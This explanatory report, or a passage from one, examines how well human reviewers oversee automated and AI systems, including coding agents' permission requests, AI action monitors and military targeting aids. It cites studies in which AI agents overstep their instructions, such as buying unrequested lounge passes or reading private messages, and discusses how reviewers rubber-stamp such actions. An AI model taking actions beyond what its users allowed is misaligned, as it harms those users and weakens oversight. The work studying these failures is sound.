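Air traffic controllers also get many false alerts, but these seem to do much less harm. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar data on 495 alerts warning that two aircraft were about to come too close. About 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58% across control centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody responded to, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion paper by the same team, reached the same conclusion from 497 alerts at five facilities.

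The most likely explanation is that controllers form their own understanding of the traffic by watching it constantly. An alert usually concerns a pair of aircraft they already know about, and they can check it with a glance at the radar. A real audit needs this kind of independent evidence. Without it, the only quick way to judge an alert is by how often earlier ones were right.

The controllers' alerts were also correct more than half the time, whereas only about 4% of the flags in the worked example are correct. The American data don't show how controllers would behave if so few alerts were correct, but some systems are that unreliable. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African system were false.

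It is also unclear which alerts should count as false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated from the length of alerts and controllers' responses that 62% of conflict alerts between cruising aircraft were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Not responding can be a sign of good work, because a controller who has already dealt with a conflict has no reason to respond to the alert.

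Wickens and colleagues accept that false alarms cause cry-wolf behaviour in other fields, including health care. An officer who reviews network actions seems closer to the doctor than to the controller, because the flags are mostly false, they arrive without context, and the officer may never learn whether an approval did harm. An officer who already knew what was happening at the depot would be in a much better position.

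*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent). False alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. A monitor with many false alarms and few known misses could therefore lead reviewers to discount its flags but still assume that unflagged actions are fine.

### How often people approve what AI agents propose

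Software developers now face a similar situation many times a day, when coding agents ask for permission to run commands. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Most of the requests were probably safe, so these high approval rates don't by themselves show rubber-stamping. Reviewers in the worked example approve 96% of flags when they are doing the job well. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at OpenAI that reviews actions a coding agent wants to take outside its restricted workspace. In one snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99%. But it refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the coding agent overstepped its instructions.

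Comparing approval rates for different kinds of request can be more informative. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of its requests for permission. They are evidently willing to refuse, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they think it is dangerous.

Giving people a case known to be bad is a better way to measure scrutiny. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

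The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its automatic checker. Most importantly, nothing marked the dangerous command as suspicious, so the result shows how poorly people can review without a flag, not how they respond to one. If reviewers in the worked example performed this badly, the system would stop only 12% of harmful actions, but their approval rate would rise only from 96% to 99%.

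High approval rates can also have causes other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners' permission decisions (2026), suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. The request may also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. Users typically see a command but not its effects, and approving a routine-looking command to run a script can authorise whatever code the script contains.

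People who review an AI agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of seven types of action. The survey doesn't show why, but high stakes evidently don't guarantee close review.

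Rising approval over time is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, since the number of comments partly depends on how many faults a reviewer finds. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and accept that better code could explain the rise.

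Some users stop reviewing individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new Claude Code users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved towards supervisory control, and the approval rate for the remaining requests would not measure how well they supervised.

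*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of an escalated audit. People without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to decide on every action. For another group of 44, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other 10 to them, including all seven that went too far.

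Filtering the actions did not make reviewers stricter. They approved 46.1% of the out-of-bounds actions when the model had filtered the list, compared with 40.3% when they saw everything. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if reviewing fewer cases led to better decisions. Reviewers in the filtered group were no stricter although they spent longer on each decision, about 12 seconds instead of eight. The model sent the reviewers every out-of-bounds action, so all of the failures were theirs, and the system stopped only 54% of those actions.

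Some of the actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 84% of people in the filtered group allowed and many users would welcome. Without that action, the approval rates are 40% and 32%. The requests used the same neutral wording in both groups and did not warn that the model had found anything wrong. Yan therefore tested whether people do better with fewer cases, but not whether an explicit warning makes them more alert. To test that, researchers could show the same 10 actions to two groups and tell only one group why the model had stopped each action.

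## Which changes make review more thorough

Yan's participants were no stricter when software had filtered their cases, so shorter lists alone probably won't improve reviews. People who blame misplaced trust want better training, while critics of the Gaza target lists want limits on pace and volume. The Minab strike is a reason to check targets against separate evidence. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on soldiers at war, so most of the evidence comes from students, doctors and airport screeners.

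### Training

After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, which Hawley thinks was perhaps its most important change. The Army also added oversight to the chain of people who approve an engagement. Instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classification of a track and added incidents like those of 2003 to the course. Crews received more training when Weapon Safe replaced the failed standby arrangement, because it changed how they used the system.

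In 2017 Hawley thought the Army still had a long way to go. Courses were not much longer, and most of the new material had been added to an old curriculum. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when a test departed from its script and crews met something they had not trained for. A course that adds material on two famous mistakes may mostly teach people to recognise those two.

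In 2005, the Defense Science Board called for exercises with unannounced surprises. A crew that knows an exercise is about false missile tracks will look for them and learn little about noticing one on an ordinary day. The off-script failures suggest that crews were still not getting enough practice with surprises more than a decade later.

Hawley's team also tested a different kind of course with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Expert operators taught it through deliberate practice, which for Hawley means giving trainees hard cases that stretch their skill. He writes in Armed Forces Journal that the training worked and was well received, but he gives no scores. The Army then let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part.

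Hawley says operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army usually reassigns them sooner. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester also found that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

An easier option is to warn people about automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in an experiment published in 2000 that a warning reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning would therefore help auditors avoid approving bad proposals that a monitor flags, but not help them catch the ones it misses. The West Point cadets' low error rate is also encouraging, though it may reflect who they were as much as what they had learned.

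### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated flying task that they would have to justify either their overall performance or one part of it, such as the accuracy of their decisions or their response times. Participants who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Accountability for speed did not bring the same benefit.

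Armies often already hold people accountable for speed. Staff who used the Gospel in Gaza felt that the army judged them by how many targets they produced. An audit log could have a similar effect if it records how long each case waited but nobody checks whether the decision was right.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. In the study with the false engine fire, telling them they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people.

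Whom reviewers answer to also matters. In a 1999 research review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what answer their audience wants. A reviewer whose commander is demanding more targets knows what answer the commander wants. It would be better for reviewers to answer to an inspector from outside the chain of command. The inspector should examine refusals as well as approvals, since a reviewer who answers only for bad approvals can avoid blame by blocking everything. In the earlier example of a monitor that sends reviewers 209 flags a day, re-examining one decision in 20 for 10 minutes each would take about an hour and three-quarters a day.

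### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In the depot case, the software could show the network traffic and prompt the officer to say what is happening before it reveals the agent's conclusion.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI to help find abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They did not take longer. This is a mixed result for an audit, because a reviewer who disagrees more often will stop more bad actions but also more sound ones.

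The radiologists would have had to study the X-ray anyway. An officer who now reads only a summary would need extra time to look at the traffic. If that took three minutes a case, reviewing 209 flags would take about 10 more hours a day, or nearly one more person on a 12-hour shift.

People may also resent the extra step. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An officer who dislikes the question can type "unsure" every time. Judging first also did not protect the participants in the drone experiment, who had only a faint memory to go on, so the procedure probably works best when the reviewer has clear evidence to examine.

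### A second reviewer

Adding a second person helps less than one might expect if both people look at the same thing. The experiment that tested warnings about automation bias also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

Separate evidence should help more. In the earlier example, the monitor flags nine of the day's 10 harmful actions, of which six are plainly wrong and three look almost normal in the network logs. One officer reading the logs stops 6.7 harmful actions on average, or 67% of the 10. A second officer reading the same logs would catch most of the obvious ones the first had missed but probably none of those that look almost normal, which raises the total to about 70%. If the second officer phoned the depot instead and caught 80% of the flagged actions the first had missed,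 the total would reach 85%. Reviewing every flag twice would take about 70 hours a day instead of 35, so an army might reserve the second review for actions that are hard to undo.

A second reviewer can catch some of a machine's errors even if the reviewer is less accurate overall. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a retired general's comparison between a young tank gunner, who could qualify by identifying 80% of vehicles on flash cards, and experimental algorithms that were right about 98.8% of the time. The article uses this comparison to question why human action should be the safety standard. Suppose the algorithm sorts 1,000 vehicles into friend and foe and gets 12 wrong. A gunner who judged the same vehicles independently with 80% accuracy would spot about 10 of the errors, but would also dispute about 198 correct answers. The gunner should not overrule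 the machine each time they disagree, but a disagreement is a good reason to look again if there is time. In practice the gunner would probably catch fewer than 10 errors, because smoke makes vehicles harder to identify for both people and algorithms.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk, with a limit on how much delay the rule may cause. It also offers a script of five questions for the legal officer. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not depend on the AI, which is the right thing to ask. But in the article's opening scenario, the commander has 90 seconds and the lawyer has 30, or six seconds per question. Nobody can verify a target in six seconds, so the script works only if someone gathered the independent evidence earlier. The article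 offers both ideas for units to try and reports no results.

A machine can also do the second review, as when Central Command used AI to re-verify its intelligence after Minab, but like a human reviewer, it needs separate evidence.

### Planted test cases

Airports can use threat image projection to test screeners while they work. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. This gives managers a detection rate for each screener, and because screeners see more weapons, it may counteract the tendency to miss rare items.

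Laboratory evidence offers some support for the second purpose. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people searching for rare targets missed fewer of them if they had short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback. The benefit carried over when targets became rare again.

An escalated audit could have much the same effect by mixing invented bad proposals into the queue. Mixing ten a day in among the 209 flags would raise the share of bad cases from about 4% to nearly 9% and take an extra hour and 40 minutes.

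Planted cases may be even more useful for measuring reviewers than for giving them practice. Approval rates barely distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, but planted cases do so quickly. Suppose each reviewer gets 20 planted bad proposals and must refuse at least 17 to pass. A reviewer who catches 95% of bad proposals would pass about 98% of the time, while one who catches half would pass about once in 800 attempts. At 10 minutes each, the 20 cases would take a little over three hours, which an army could spread over a month.

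The planted cases have to resemble real ones. If they are all crude, a reviewer can score 95% on them and still approve the subtle action that matters. They also need to be rare enough that nobody refuses or ignores a real emergency because they assume it is a test.

Testing officers with invented proposals is much easier to do safely on a network than with weapons. If the officer approves one, the software can discard the approval. A false aircraft on a Patriot crew's screen during combat could distract them from a real missile, so air defence would have to rely on exercises.

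### Caps, rest and refusal by default

Medicine has long experience with limits on workload. After newspaper reports in the 1980s about laboratories that rushed tests for cervical cancer, American law limited each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That allows just under five minutes a slide. A cap removes one reason to rush, though it can't make anyone look carefully. Inspectors can check compliance by counting slides.

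A cap of 50 cases per 12-hour shift, at 10 minutes each, would leave a reviewer about 30% of the shift free. Reviewing the 209 daily flags would then take five people instead of three, but the slack would help keep the queue short.

The evidence on mandatory rest is more mixed. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported that hospital interns made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one with shorter shifts. But in a larger trial in children's intensive care units, published in 2020, doctors made more serious errors on the schedule without 24-hour shifts. Doctors on that schedule each looked after an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter shifts no longer appeared to do harm.

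Resting half the reviewers and giving their cases to the other half could be a mistake, because it would increase the workload of those still on duty. Rest rules therefore need more staff, which a headquarters may not have in the first days of a war.

The last kind of limit sets what happens when nobody answers in time. Refusal by default exposes an overload that a veto alone would hide, but it can also block many actions. In the earlier example of a queue with 5.4 cases an hour, about three in four decisions came after a 30-minute deadline, and refusal by default would have blocked all of those actions.

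With 200 sound actions for every nine harmful ones, refusing by default does less damage than approving by default only if letting a harmful action through is at least 22 times as bad as blocking a sound one. That is probably true of wiping a server but probably not of a ten-minute firewall block, so using one default for every type of action makes little sense.

### When delay kills

Soldiers' serious objection to most of these remedies is that people die while the reviewer is thinking. In their Small Wars Journal article, Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton argue that a rigid rule requiring approval in real time could lead to American and civilian deaths. Wesley is a retired general who was deputy commander of Army Futures Command, and Poynton heads a defence technology company, so he has an interest in the outcome. They picture an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has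 seconds to confirm the system's decision. They write that the click may reassure the public but may also "become a ritual".

They are clearly right about incoming missiles. Hawley, who spent decades warning about Patriot's automatic mode, agrees that a large missile attack needs a high level of automation, and that people who supervise the automation too closely could be overwhelmed. If a missile will land in five minutes, a ten-minute review ends too late to affect the decision.

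But a missile in flight is an unusual target. An extra hour spent checking a fixed site like the one in Minab would have hindered the campaign very little. Commanders may answer that the first day is different, because surprise matters and ships can leave port. That is a reason to check sites in the weeks before the war, when planners were still adding hundreds of them to the list.

The difficult cases are in between, such as a mobile launcher that will move within the hour or a request for help from troops under fire. In these cases, the time allowed for review should depend on how soon the target will move or do harm. A staff that applies the tempo of air defence to everything will review some recommendations faster than it needs to.

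Wesley and Poynton would move much of the human judgement earlier. A commander would, for example, authorise a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles in a certain area for one hour, with set confidence thresholds and a way to abort. They would keep the strongest requirements for direct human review for populated areas and for systems that select human targets. This is sensible because it puts the decision at a point when there is time to think. But limits set in advance can also replace judgement about the individual case. One such limit was the Israeli directive that reportedly approved strikes on any target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

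### What the rules ask for

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service (2026) disagrees, saying that a person must decide to deploy the weapon with appropriate care, but that the weapon may then operate autonomously and the directive does not require anyone to approve each attack.

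The directive also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover an agent that cuts off a depot's network connection, however much damage the agent did. It is unclear whether the directive covers software that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

This text dates from 2023 and may not last. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress.

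Patriot's history suggests that a vague requirement achieves little. Hawley writes that for about 20 years air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. Officials confidently said that they met the requirement even when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, mentions automation bias by name. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding, and it does not specify how much training is enough or how to tell whether the training worked.

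The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have not settled the basic wording. According to The Cove, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while the United States, Britain and NATO each use a softer phrase. The group of government experts was still meeting on 1 September 2026, when a Human Rights Watch representative addressed it (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

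Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, appears to record the same hearing, and its witnesses included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. The commission examines human rights and does not write laws. The most relevant bill was already two months old by then.

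Members of both parties introduced that bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled systems. Because of the "or", a person who only watches and can intervene might satisfy this requirement. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target with a second source that was not generated exclusively by AI.

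The second-source rule comes closer than anything else in these texts to requiring independent evidence, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. People made the outdated database entry, so an officer who checked an AI's recommendation against it would have complied with the bill. A better rule would require a recent source that the AI had not used. The bill also exempts missile defence systems altogether. That makes sense for incoming missiles, but the exemption would still cover Patriot when it mistakes a friendly jet for a missile.

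The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill contains a broader proposal, and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) calls the bill the most likely place for any limits. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would require ways for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind each target, and the collection of reports on failures and near misses. It would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS notes that it does not specify what that judgement would involve.

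The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it would cover decision-support systems. It requires guidelines for AI that recommends targets or influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The matter was still unsettled on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include such protections in the final bill.

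None of these texts sets a minimum time for a review, a maximum caseload or a share of bad proposals that reviewers must catch. Other fields do set such numbers. For example, American technicians who screen cervical slides may read at most 100 a day and must regularly pass a ten-slide test with a score of at least 90%. An army could set numbers for each type of decision, since no single number would suit both a missile crew and a planning staff.

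The House bill would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within a year how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The Pentagon would not have to report how many mistakes the reviewers had caught, so Congress would learn very little about the benefits of the checks. It would learn much more if the report included the reviewers' scores on planted cases.
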